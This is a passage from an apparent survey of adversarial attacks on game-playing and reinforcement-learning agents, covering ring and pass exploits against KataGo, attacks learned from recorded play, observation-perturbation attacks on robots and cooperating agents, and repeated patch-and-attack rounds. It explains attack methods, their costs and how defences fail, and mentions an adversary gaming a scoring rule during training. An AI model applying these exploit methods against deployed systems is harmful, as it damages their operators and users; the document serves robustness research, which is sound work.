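However, an attack can take fewer games than a particular method used. An attacker who thought of placing random stones around the edge of the board, as one of the hand-written players does, would probably need only an afternoon to beat KataGo playing without search. Rate limits also do little to stop someone who has learned an exploit from game records, as the Go expert on Wang's team did, because that person needs only enough games to carry it out. The long waiting times therefore apply to an attacker who has to discover a weakness from scratch and has no similar program to practise on.

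### Estimating the queries

The number of queries can be estimated from how A-MCTS-S works, with three assumptions:

- A game lasts 200 moves, 100 of them by the adversary. Individual games against KataGo on the full-size board reached the decisive capture at around move 200 or later, but games on smaller boards should be shorter.
- The adversary uses 600 visits for every move in training. KataGo's own training saves compute by searching some moves less, but Wang and colleagues switched this option off.
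- Each visit requires one new query of the victim's network.

This gives 600 × 100 = 60,000 queries per game, or about 61 billion over the cyclic-adversary's whole training and 5.5 billion over the pass-adversary's. The third assumption makes these numbers too high, because the search stores the network's outputs and several visits can pass through the same victim position, which needs only one query. Shorter games would reduce the numbers further. Even if the real count were a quarter of the estimate, the cyclic-adversary would still have made about 15 billion queries.

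If an operator sold access to the network and allowed 1,000 queries a second, the attacker would need almost two years to make 61 billion queries. Halving the adversary's search would halve the queries per game, but the adversary would plan less carefully and might need more games to learn the same strategy.

### Search during the match

A trained adversary still needs computation for every move. With 600 visits, it makes up to 600 queries to a copy of the victim's network and 600 evaluations of its own much smaller network. This is about 15 percent of the computation KataGo uses at 4,096 visits and less than 0.01 percent of what it uses at ten million, so the adversary does not win by searching more than the victim.

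When KataGo plays without search, the adversary uses at least 75 times as much computation as its victim. The adversary uses 600 visits per move, while KataGo evaluates one position, or up to eight if it averages over the board's orientations. The pass-adversary's 99.9 percent win rate in this setting would not qualify under Tseng and colleagues' rule that an adversary may not use more computation per move than the victim. A developer who wants to know whether an equally limited opponent could beat the program would need a different experiment. The adversary uses less computation than the victim once the victim uses a little over 600 visits per move.

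### Learning from recorded play

Some attackers cannot play millions of games against the victim. Casper's undergraduate thesis, *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car. Running a physical car through millions of staged encounters would be very expensive, but recordings of its ordinary driving may be plentiful. From these recordings, the attacker can see what the car did but can't find out what it would have done if another driver had acted differently.

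Casper tested an attack for this situation in the simulated football game that he and his colleagues used again in their later work on reading activations. The adversary controls the opposing team and doesn't alter anything the victim sees. The attack has four steps:

1. Record the victim's states, actions and rewards in ordinary games.
2. Train an imitator on the recordings.
3. Train the adversary against the imitator for 10 million timesteps.
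4. Optionally, continue training against the real victim for 5 million timesteps.

Recordings don't show how the victim would recover from a mistake it never made. An imitator that makes small errors soon reaches situations that the recordings don't cover, and is then a poor substitute for the victim. Casper therefore trained the imitator with three quarters of the reward weight on fooling a discriminator, as in the imitation attack of Bui and colleagues, and one quarter on the victim's reward from the game, which should encourage the imitator to keep playing sensible football. This requires the attacker to know the victim's reward.

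After 3 million timesteps of training, the imitator agreed with the victim on the most likely action 67 percent of the time. A football game lasts 3,000 timesteps, so this is equivalent to 1,000 games. The attacker makes no queries and plays no games at this stage, but it needs existing recordings of that much play.

The adversaries already scored well in their first games against the real victim. Ordinary adversaries, which trained against the victim for all 15 million timesteps, or 5,000 games, beat it by 11 to 12 points a game. The optional last step takes about 1,700 games against the victim, a third as many as ordinary adversaries need.

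Casper acknowledges that the evidence for the method is weak. He ran each experiment only twice, and the victims were poor players that beat untrained agents by only about 3 points a game. Adversaries trained against one victim did about as well against the other, so they may have learned to play decent football instead of exploiting anything particular to their opponent. If so, practising against any agent would have helped as much as practising against an imitation of the victim. Pretraining a third group of adversaries against an unrelated agent would have tested this.

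A stronger victim would also be a harder test of the recordings, because they cover ordinary play and exploits tend to lie outside it. Rings rarely appear in KataGo's normal games, so an imitator trained only on those games might defend a ring better or worse than KataGo does. The attack would work only if the imitator shared the weakness.

Casper also gave adversaries the imitator's predicted actions and value estimates as extra inputs, hoping they would learn from fewer games. The results varied too much between runs to tell whether they did. The worse of two kinds of imitator agreed with the victim only 27 and 36 percent of the time in its two runs, yet it seemed to help more than the better one, which suggests the results are unreliable.

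### Low-query attacks that alter the victim's inputs

Two methods from 2025 need far fewer queries than the Go attacks, but they are input attacks, not adversarial policies, because they change what the victim observes. The attacker needs access to the victim's sensors or the connection that carries their data, and this access makes up for much of the information the attacker lacks.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, November 2025) attacks simulated robots that learned to move using camera images. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A generator network produces the changes, and a second network, the shadow critic, estimates how much reward the victim will collect on the altered images. The generator learns to minimise this estimate, while a discriminator pushes it towards changes that are hard to see.

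In one task, an attack by Huang and colleagues cut a simulated cheetah's reward for running from 859 to 1.6. Training the attack took 160,000 steps in the real simulator and 800,000 victim queries, while the two learned attacks they compared it with needed about 4 million of each. The attacker has gray-box access because it queries the victim on images of its own choosing, although Huang and colleagues call the method black-box.

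The attack needs fewer real steps partly because it uses a world model, a network trained to predict the next image and reward. The world model generates four imagined steps for each real one. The attacker must query the victim for an action at every step, real or imagined, so 160,000 real steps require 800,000 queries. When Huang and colleagues removed the world model, the attack worked about equally well with the same number of victim queries, but it needed 800,000 real steps.

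Once trained, SEBA makes no queries during the attack. SimBA, an older method for fooling image classifiers, needs no training but makes 400 queries at every step of the attack. After 2,000 steps, it has made as many queries as SEBA does in all of its training. A fair comparison of the two methods therefore has to count queries made both in training and during the attack.

The second paper, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (August 2025), allows the attacker no queries to the victims' policies. The victims are teams of cooperating agents. The attacker also never sees their actions or rewards and cannot use their training environment, but it can make small changes to what each agent observes.

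In the Misalign attack, the attacker first collects observations and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. Teammates who see the same scene have related observations, so the prediction error is normally small. During the attack, the attacker looks for changes δ, limited to ε per coordinate, that make the error as large as possible:

maximize (1/n) · Σ ‖ f(o₋ᵢ + δ₋ᵢ) − (oᵢ + δᵢ) ‖², summed over the n agents

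Here oᵢ is agent i's observation and o₋ᵢ is the observations of all the other agents. The agents end up with conflicting information about the situation. In StarCraft, for example, they might each see a different enemy as the weakest and split their fire.

The Hadamard attack requires knowing only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, so the attacker doesn't need to read the observations themselves. The attack adds +ε or −ε to each coordinate in a fixed pattern that shifts each agent's observation in a direction perpendicular to the others' shifts. With two agents and two coordinates, one agent's observation shifts by (+ε, +ε) and the other's by (+ε, −ε). If both agents are chasing the same object, they now see it in different places.

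The experiments covered 22 tasks in which agents collect food, fetch shelves in a warehouse or fight in StarCraft. In six of the ten food tasks, one of the two attacks did at least as well as an attack that imitates the victims from recorded observations and actions. The Hadamard attack hardly beat random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps. Both attacks exploit the need for consistent information, which almost any cooperating team has, so the attacker needs to learn little about the particular team. An opponent in a two-player game can't exploit this need.

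| Attack | What the attacker controls | Victim queries in training | Victim queries during the attack | What the attacker uses instead of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic-adversary | Its own moves | Up to about 61 billion (estimate) | Up to 600 per move | Nothing |
| Attack from recorded play | Its own moves | None | None | Recorded games and the victim's reward, plus an optional 1,700 or so games against the victim |
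| SEBA | The victim's camera image | 800,000 | None | Nothing (the world model replaces simulator steps) |
| Misalign | The agents' observations | None | None | 1,000 to 5,000 steps of recorded observations |
| Hadamard | The agents' observations | None | None | The number of agents, and the size and range of their observations |

### Reading a curve of win rate against budget

Wang and colleagues measured the cyclic-adversary's win rate throughout its training. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, three points on the curve are:

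| V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training compute | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The last 1,017 GPU-days, 46 percent of the total, raised the win rate by 1.7 percentage points. Even that gain may be noise, because the 94 percent win rate comes from about 50 games and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 99 percent. The extra training probably helped more against victims that search deeper, which the adversary was facing by then. But the "14 percent of the compute" figure is nearly twice what an attacker needs to reach a 94 percent win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

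Stopping training early would have made the victim look more robust than it was. At about 220 million training steps, the adversary still won almost no games at 4,096 visits, and a team that ran out of money then could have reported that search solves the problem. By 750 GPU-days, the same adversary was winning nearly two games in three.

A failed attack at a small budget shows only that one method, from one starting point, did not find a winning strategy within that budget. If an adversary loses all 50 of its test games, its true win rate could still be as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to the adversary tested and does not limit how often a better one could win.

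A failed attack is more informative if the same attack, with the same budget, beats a comparable victim. The victim that withstood it is then probably harder to exploit by that method, though perhaps not by others. Score margins can also show progress that the win rate does not. The cyclic-adversary lost to KataGo at 4,096 visits by gradually smaller margins before its win rate rose sharply, and the pass-adversary's average winning margin kept growing after its win rate had reached nearly 100 percent. If the win rate is stuck at zero, shrinking losing margins are a reason to continue training, while constant ones may mean that the adversary is learning nothing.

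The curve should also start with what an attacker achieves without any training. Peng and colleagues found that making one member of a cooperating team act at random can greatly increase the team's failure rate. They used this result to criticize an earlier attack in which the attacker takes over a teammate, since the team may fail because it lost an ally and not because the adversary learned anything. Starting the curve with a random teammate would separate these two causes.

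Measuring the budget in games instead of compute can change the shape of the curve. The pass-adversary's victims never searched, so its compute grows in proportion to training steps, and its curve has the same shape plotted against either. The cyclic-adversary's compute rises steeply at the end, when its victims search deeply, and its last 1,017 GPU-days produced relatively few games. The flat end of its curve would look much shorter if plotted against games.

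A curve can also show that a larger budget would not improve an attack. The Misalign attack did about as well with 1,000 steps of recorded observations as with up to 100,000, so a defender would gain little by limiting an eavesdropper to a few thousand steps. By contrast, the win rate against KataGo rose by 29 points between 750 and 1,206 GPU-days of training, so raising the compute needed for training could matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared curves when they attacked a later KataGo that had trained on ring positions, and found that each point of win rate took more compute than before.

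## What happens when the victim can change?

A frozen victim makes an attack easier to train and its win rate easier to interpret. But developers repair their systems, and KataGo's developer has retrained it more than once on positions from known attacks. A win rate against a repaired victim shows whether the repair stopped an existing attack if the adversary trained before the repair, and whether the victim is still vulnerable to new attacks if the adversary trained afterward.

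### What each experiment measures

The rock-paper-scissors victim from earlier plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, so it loses 0.25 per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper. If the developer moves the extra weight from rock to scissors, which beats paper, the victim gains 0.25 per game against that opponent. But an attacker who studies the patched victim will switch to rock and win 0.25 per game again, so the patch leaves the victim as exploitable as before.

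The old attack, like any attack, gives only a lower bound on the patched victim's exploitability. The bound is probably loose because the developer chose the patch to raise the victim's score against this particular adversary, and a patch can do that without making the victim robust to other adversaries.

An adapting victim has no single policy to attack. It plays π₁ in the first round, π₂ in the second and so on, while the attacker plays α₁, α₂ and so on. The natural measure is the victim's total score over T rounds:

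v(π₁, α₁) + v(π₂, α₂) + … + v(π_T, α_T)

| Victim | Attack | What the result estimates | Attacker's gain per game in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Trained against this victim | A lower bound on the victim's exploitability | 0.25 |
| Patched | The old one | Whether the patch stops that attack | −0.25 |
| Patched | A fresh one, trained after the patch | A lower bound on the patched victim's exploitability | 0.25 |
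| Adapting | Any, and it may change too | The total over all rounds | Depends on how the victim adapts |

Whoever moves last has an advantage, because they can respond to what the other side has already done. In any game,

max_π min_α v(π, α) ≤ min_α max_π v(π, α)

When the victim commits first, the attacker can pick the most damaging reply. When the attacker commits first, the victim can pick its best reply. If each player must name a single move in rock-paper-scissors, whoever goes second always wins, so the victim's payoff is −1 if it commits first and 1 if the attacker does. This gap closes if the players can randomize, because a victim that plays each move a third of the time can announce its strategy in advance and still average a payoff of 0. The advantage of moving last is therefore only the amount by which the first mover falls short of perfect play. For a frozen victim π, that amount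 is the exploitability e(π).

No practical Go program plays perfectly, so an attacker who adapts after the victim is fixed should be able to find something to exploit, given enough resources. Nearly all the experiments on defences gave the attacker this advantage. It is therefore not very surprising that a new attack beat each defence, and it is more useful to know how many resources the attack took and how much search the victim needed to stop it.

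### Retraining the robot runner

Gleave and colleagues tried defending the runner in You Shall Not Pass by continuing its training against the adversarial blocker. One version trained only against the adversary, and another faced either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. Both learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87 percent to around 10 percent.

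Retraining made both runners worse against ordinary opponents. The one retrained only against the adversary could no longer play properly against an ordinary blocker. The other lost 57 percent of its games to an ordinary blocker, up from 48 percent before retraining. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against ordinary opponents but are easy for an adversary to manipulate.

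Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, by physically tripping the runner, and they also beat the original runner. Gleave and colleagues take the tripping as a sign that retraining does protect against attacks that work by confusing the victim, and they suggest that more rounds might protect against a wider range of adversaries. They ran only one round, so they didn't test that suggestion. Tripping the runner is closer to ordinary blocking than falling over at a distance is, so the new wins are weaker evidence of a blind spot.

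### KataGo's patches and the attacks that followed

A rule in KataGo's code stopped the pass-adversary, but the next attack used the ring exploit. Nobody has a similarly simple rule for judging rings, so David Wu changed KataGo's training instead. In December 2022 he collected positions from the cyclic-adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of empty neighbouring points. KataGo then started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from these positions. Because KataGo plays both sides, these games show it what happens to a player who leaves a ring undefended.

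This small change stopped the old attack. Just before the change, the cyclic-adversary won all 50 games against a KataGo network using 200 visits. Five months later, Wang and colleagues found that it won none of 50 games against a newer network at 32 visits and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. The second result puts its true win rate at 1,600 visits below about 1 percent. It still won 5.9 percent of games when the newer network played without search.

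Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, first against an earlier patched network and then against the newer one. It won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, or 17.5 percent, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 33 percent. It still won by capturing rings, but in the published example game the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. The adversary had also become more specialized, and its win rate against the original, unpatched KataGo fell from 97.3 to 55.8 percent.

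The team stopped because of a conference deadline. They roughly estimated from the training curve that reaching a win rate above 90 percent at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. This suggested that, with much more of this training, attacking KataGo might take too much compute.

Tseng and colleagues tested that possibility on a network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a full year. By then Wu had added more ring positions that online players had found, and the share of such games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. Two new adversaries beat this network. One, whose training continued from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had just retrained, again won by capturing rings. It won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

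The other, the gift-adversary, exploits a different weakness. Go's superko rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The gift-adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives it two stones to capture. KataGo plays as if it could capture one stone in return, but superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids. Even without superko, the gift would be pointless. The adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

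Tseng and colleagues had to intervene in training to find this exploit. Partway through, the adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. It did this in 59 percent of games until the researchers counted those games as losses, and it stopped entirely once they made the penalty worse than an ordinary loss.

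In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift-adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It builds a larger, more elongated ring, and it won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Training started from the same 2023 adversary and took only 293 more GPU-days. The win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

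The estimate of 10,000 GPU-days was a poor guide to a later attack, which reached a 75 percent win rate with a small fraction of that compute against a network with over twice as much training on rings, though the victims and target win rates differ. An attacker doesn't have to keep improving the same ring, and another shape may take much less compute to learn.

In May 2024, KataGo's developer also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because that would have required merging a new version of KataGo into their modified code. Their results therefore apply to the last of the smaller networks.

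### Nine rounds of alternating training

Wu's patches used a small number of positions chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no Go knowledge, with an adversary and a victim training in turn. They started from the original KataGo network and the cyclic-adversary, and each of the nine rounds had two steps:

1. The victim trains until it stops improving against the latest adversary. It plays 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.
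2. The adversary trains against the new, frozen victim until it wins most games at a chosen search setting or runs out of its compute budget.

In each defence step, the victim soon learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits, and it also beat all the earlier adversaries. The victims' training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. They remained vulnerable when they searched very little, and even at 256 visits they seldom won every game against an opponent that any amateur could beat.

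The final victim also became weaker at ordinary Go, although it is still far stronger than any human. The original KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The ninth adversary, which trained last, won 59 percent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. All nine adversaries used rings. They differed mainly in the group of stones inside the ring, which was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds and a compact diamond in the last. A person who could handle one of these attacks could handle nearly all of them, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

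At 4,096 visits, an attacker would win more often with the original KataGo, which won 66 percent, than with the ninth adversary. But the original is a much larger network that needed about three times as much training compute and used 4,096 visits of its own, compared with the adversary's 600. The adversary's result is alarming only because it used so little training compute and search and plays so badly otherwise.

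The ninth adversary had an advantage that an outsider might not have, since it descended from adversaries that had trained against every intermediate victim. To see what an attacker could do without them, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone:

- One started from an early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary's training, before that adversary had learned to use rings. It discovered a ring attack of its own, in which it leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture and the victim fails to take them. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.
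- The other started from the finished cyclic-adversary. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

Both adversaries use 600 visits, slightly more than a victim at 512, so they might have won by searching more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversaries' search to 64 visits. These two and the gift-adversary still won between 55 and 91 percent of games against their victims at 512 visits. Even without any search, they won between 13 and 29 percent.

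### Changing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group of stones is safe that fails on large groups. Each layer of a transformer can draw on information from the whole board, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go, using only games it played against itself, to see whether it would avoid the problem.

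The network has 16 layers, and training took 563 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits, and slightly above that level when it uses 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals, which is consistent with the estimate, but three games are too few to confirm it.

The original cyclic-adversary occasionally beat the transformer, and after another 409 GPU-days of training it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer became vulnerable to rings early in its training, and the vulnerability showed no sign of going away as training continued.

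Convolution is probably not the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only one, because the transformer was vulnerable too. Its 16 layers may be too few to follow a ring around a full-size board, but then a smaller board should help, and the transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards. It also misjudged a ring that the team had built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. A much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since an opponent that evaluates positions in exactly the same way may never expose the mistake.

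*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reports a more encouraging result from alternating convolutional and transformer layers. Ju and colleagues took 24 games in which the cyclic-adversary had built a ring and replayed each from that point 30 times, for a total of 720 games. The adversary won 70.44 percent of these against a purely convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. Because every replay began with the ring already on the board, the mixed network must be handling rings better.

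However, the adversary had trained only against KataGo, so this experiment tests a changed victim against an old attack. The paper reports no new attack on the mixed network, and the 24 percent can't be compared with the 78 percent against Tseng's transformer. To save compute, Ju and colleagues also trained both networks on a million games by strong human players instead of through self-play. The improvement might come partly from an interaction between the network's design and the human games.

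### How much harder did the defences make the attack?

The table lists the fresh attacks on Go programs. The compute column shows the adversary's total training compute, including that of the adversary it started from, divided by the victim's. The KataGo figures use Tseng and colleagues' newer estimates, such as 21,681 GPU-days for the original network, which are higher than Wang and colleagues' minimum.

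| Victim | Adversary started from | Earlier practice on a partly defended victim | Compute | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic-adversary | Yes | 13% | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint (gift exploit) | No | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adversary from May 2023 | Yes | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
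| KataGo, May 2024 | Adversary from May 2023 | Yes | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Eighth-round adversary | Yes | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Early checkpoint | No | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Cyclic-adversary | No | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer | Cyclic-adversary | Not applicable (no training against attacks) | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

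Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences make attacks harder but not impossible, and that attackers have the advantage. No defended program withstood every new attack. None met the team's standard of "human robustness" either, which requires that a program not lose through mistakes a person would easily avoid. An amateur could counter any of the ring attacks in the later experiments by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring.

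But the nine rounds helped more than this conclusion suggests. The cyclic-adversary won 94 percent of games against KataGo with only the passing patch, after about 1,200 GPU-days of training. An adversary trained from the same early checkpoint for about 1,400 GPU-days won 4 percent against the final victim of the nine rounds. Both victims used 4,096 visits, a search setting that needs only ordinary hardware.

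It is unclear whether the final victim's resistance to the outside adversaries would last. Both outside adversaries had stopped improving, but the cyclic-adversary had also stalled before its win rate suddenly rose. The ninth adversary's wins show that the final victim has weaknesses at high search that the outside adversaries failed to find.

The third column suggests one reason. Every adversary that beat a ring-trained victim at 4,096 visits or more had already trained against a less thoroughly defended one, or descended from an adversary that had. The three without that training often won at 512 visits, but their attacks broke down against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues consider several explanations, including the starting point, the sequence of victims and the total compute. They note that the adversary that beat the May 2024 network doesn't fit neatly, because it trained against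 that network alone. It does fit the pattern in the table, though, because it started from an adversary that had already beaten a patched KataGo.

These results come from only a handful of runs, and the ninth adversary also used three to five times as much compute as the two outsiders. If the pattern holds, however, access to intermediate versions of a defended program could matter as much as access to its network. KataGo publishes its intermediate networks, but a developer who ran the nine rounds privately and released only the final victim would not give attackers the same help.

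Most of the compute used to train the victim went into playing Go well, not resisting attacks, so an attacker's percentage of the total understates its compute relative to the defence. The final victim of the nine rounds took 28,296 GPU-days in total, of which about 6,600 went into the defence, including the adversaries it trained against. The outside adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits used 5 percent as much compute as the total but about 21 percent as much as the defence.

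Within the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, so attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending. Tseng and colleagues point out that defending against a known attack takes little compute, but the defender has to find the attack first. In this method the defender supplies the compute for both, while an outside attacker needs only enough for one attack that works.

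The ratio also depends on choices within the experiment. The victims used 300 visits in their own training games but up to 1,024 against some adversaries, which makes each game take more compute. In the fourth round, the adversary took 1,195 GPU-days and the victim 8, but the team later thought it could have skipped 420 of the adversary's. Still, the ratio shows that finding attacks is the bottleneck. A method that found attacks with less compute would allow many more rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program.

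### Victims that adapt while under attack

All these victims were frozen while an adversary trained against them, apart from the KataGo networks that changed on their own schedule. Tseng and colleagues suggest changing the threat model so that the victim can respond during the attack, and they describe two defences that they did not test. An online defence would keep training the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. A stateful defence would use a record of earlier interactions to recognize an attack in progress.

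A victim that learns from its games or changes over time could be much harder to attack. An adversary loses many games in training before it finds a weakness, and those games would warn the defender. Once the victim changes, the attacker's older games were also played against an opponent that no longer exists. But an attacker with a private copy of the victim can train against it without the defender seeing, then play only a few games against the real system. The victim would have to learn from those few games or change often enough that the copy goes out of date.

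The training of the ring adversary that beat the December 2023 network suggests how well an attacker can keep up with a changing victim. Over several months, Tseng and colleagues trained it against well over a dozen successively newer KataGo networks, all of them still training on ring positions. This took 1,098 GPU-days, and the adversary still won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the December network. But KataGo was not yet training on this adversary's own games. After Wu added positions from them, its win rate fell to 3 percent within months. A victim that responds to the particular attack therefore seems much harder to keep up with than one that merely keeps changing.

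Repair speed matters because the total score includes the games that the victim loses before each fix. Suppose an attacker finds a new exploit every 100 days and wins every game until the developer fixes it. The victim loses 50 percent of the time if a fix takes 50 days and 1 percent if it takes one day. In both cases, an experiment that tested the victim on a single day would measure a loss rate of either 100 percent or zero. In the nine rounds, each victim needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days to learn to beat the latest adversary, so a developer with 100 GPUs could finish the repair within a day.

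The poker program Libratus repaired its strategy overnight during a match in January 2017, when it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. The professionals looked for weaknesses during the day. At night, the program worked out better strategies for situations that its advance plan had covered poorly, using the professionals' bets to decide which situations to work on first. The repairs brought the program closer to equilibrium play in those situations and did not rely on predicting the professionals' next moves, so the professionals could not easily turn a repair against it. Libratus won by a wide margin, but the match doesn't show how much the repairs contributed, since the program also recalculated its strategy during each hand.

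A victim that adapts by trying to predict its opponent can do worse than a frozen one. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors victim always plays the move that would have beaten the attacker's last one. After the attacker plays paper, the victim plays scissors, so the attacker plays rock. The victim then plays paper, and the attacker plays scissors. An attacker who knows this rule wins every game, so the victim loses 1 per game, compared with an average of 0.25 for the frozen victim.

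A victim can adapt safely if it changes gradually and keeps its choices random. In a standard method from the theory of repeated games, the victim keeps a running score for each move, counting what that move would have earned in every game so far. It then plays the moves with higher scores somewhat more often. Over T games of rock-paper-scissors, with the size of the adjustments set to suit T, its expected average loss is at most

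√(2 · ln 3 / T)

against any attacker, including one who knows the method but can't foresee the random draws. This is about 0.05 per game over 1,000 games and 0.015 over 10,000. Over a few dozen games, it is no better than the frozen victim's 0.25, so an attacker who needs only a short match loses little.

The method has to keep a score for every strategy the victim could use, which is easy with three moves and impossible in Go, where a strategy specifies a reply to every position. A Go program could instead choose among a few networks, such as successive KataGo releases, and the same kind of guarantee would hold relative to the best of them. But if one attack beats all of them, switching between them doesn't help. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network also won 35 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. In the nine rounds, each adversary that beat its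 own victim also beat the earlier victims.

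## Which access assumptions match systems in use?

How much a developer gains by changing a victim program depends on whether attackers have a copy of it. Anyone can download the Go program KataGo and practise against it in private. By contrast, Lee Sedol could play AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat him in 2016, only in the five games of their match. Most published attacks assume the kind of access that KataGo allows, so they apply more directly to downloadable programs than to closed ones.

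| How the victim is deployed | The attacker's practice | Closest experiments | What those experiments leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program anyone can download | Unlimited private games and queries | Attacks on KataGo by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues | The attacker can also read the weights |
| A public program on someone else's server | Unlimited on a private copy, then a few live games | The same attacks | The operator chooses the version, settings and rules |
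| A private program on a server | Limited by accounts and watched by the operator | Attacks on simulated robots that learn from play alone | Limits on games, and an operator who can react |
| A closed physical or financial system | A few costly trials, plus recordings or a substitute simulator | Casper's attack from recorded football games | Errors in the simulator, and the price of a failed attempt |

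### Programs anyone can download

Wang and colleagues did not let their adversary use KataGo's weights, but a real attacker could. The published win rates may therefore understate what an attacker with enough computing power could achieve.

Wang and colleagues call a pre-trained model with fixed weights the common case, and this describes downloaded programs well. Each copy stays the same until its owner installs a new version. Training KataGo on ring positions makes the next network safer but doesn't change the copies people already have, so the results against the original network still hold for anyone who runs it. Rate limits and stateful defences don't help either, because the attacker practises on a private copy.

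An attacker can't choose how other people run KataGo. The pass-adversary could not exploit it at 32 or more visits, and few owners would use less search than that, so the pass exploit probably threatens hardly anyone. But the ring exploit works at the settings people use.

An attacker gains only knowledge from beating their own copy of KataGo. A private copy is mainly useful for training an adversary to beat someone else's copy, which often runs on a server.

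### Bots and services on a server

Whether a server runs a public or a private program matters more than the hosting itself. If the program is public, the attacker can train on a local copy and needs the server only for the final games, so it doesn't matter that one account would need 19 years to play the cyclic-adversary's training games. The Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90 percent of games on the public server KGS against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team.

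The operator may still be able to make these attacks harder. Changing the network could make the attacker's private copy a poor match, and changing the scoring rules could defeat the pass exploit. But many KataGo networks share the ring weakness, so switching from one to another may not help.

If the program is private, the attacker sees only its moves and has to find a weakness in live games. None of the Go attacks fits this case. The cyclic-adversary attack relied on up to about 61 billion queries, adjustable search settings and older versions of the victim. Some attacks on simulated robots fit better because they learn from play alone, but they assume unlimited games that nobody monitors.

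Real services can make it harder for attackers to learn from results. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers are meant to stop attacks that depend on volume, such as large numbers of queries. The final decision depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer learns little from any one attempt. A Go server can't limit feedback in this way, because both players know who won as soon as the game ends.

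Query limits do less against attackers who have a good idea of what to try. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, which suggests that saving queries took time, and a query count leaves out that human effort. The task is too different from Go to compare these numbers with the 61 billion queries used there, but a rate limit that blocks automated training could easily let an expert through.

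### Shin Jin-seo and Ke Jie against Go programs

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo. The Korea Times reports that he played with a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning at the start. According to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, the online Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin had five hours. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

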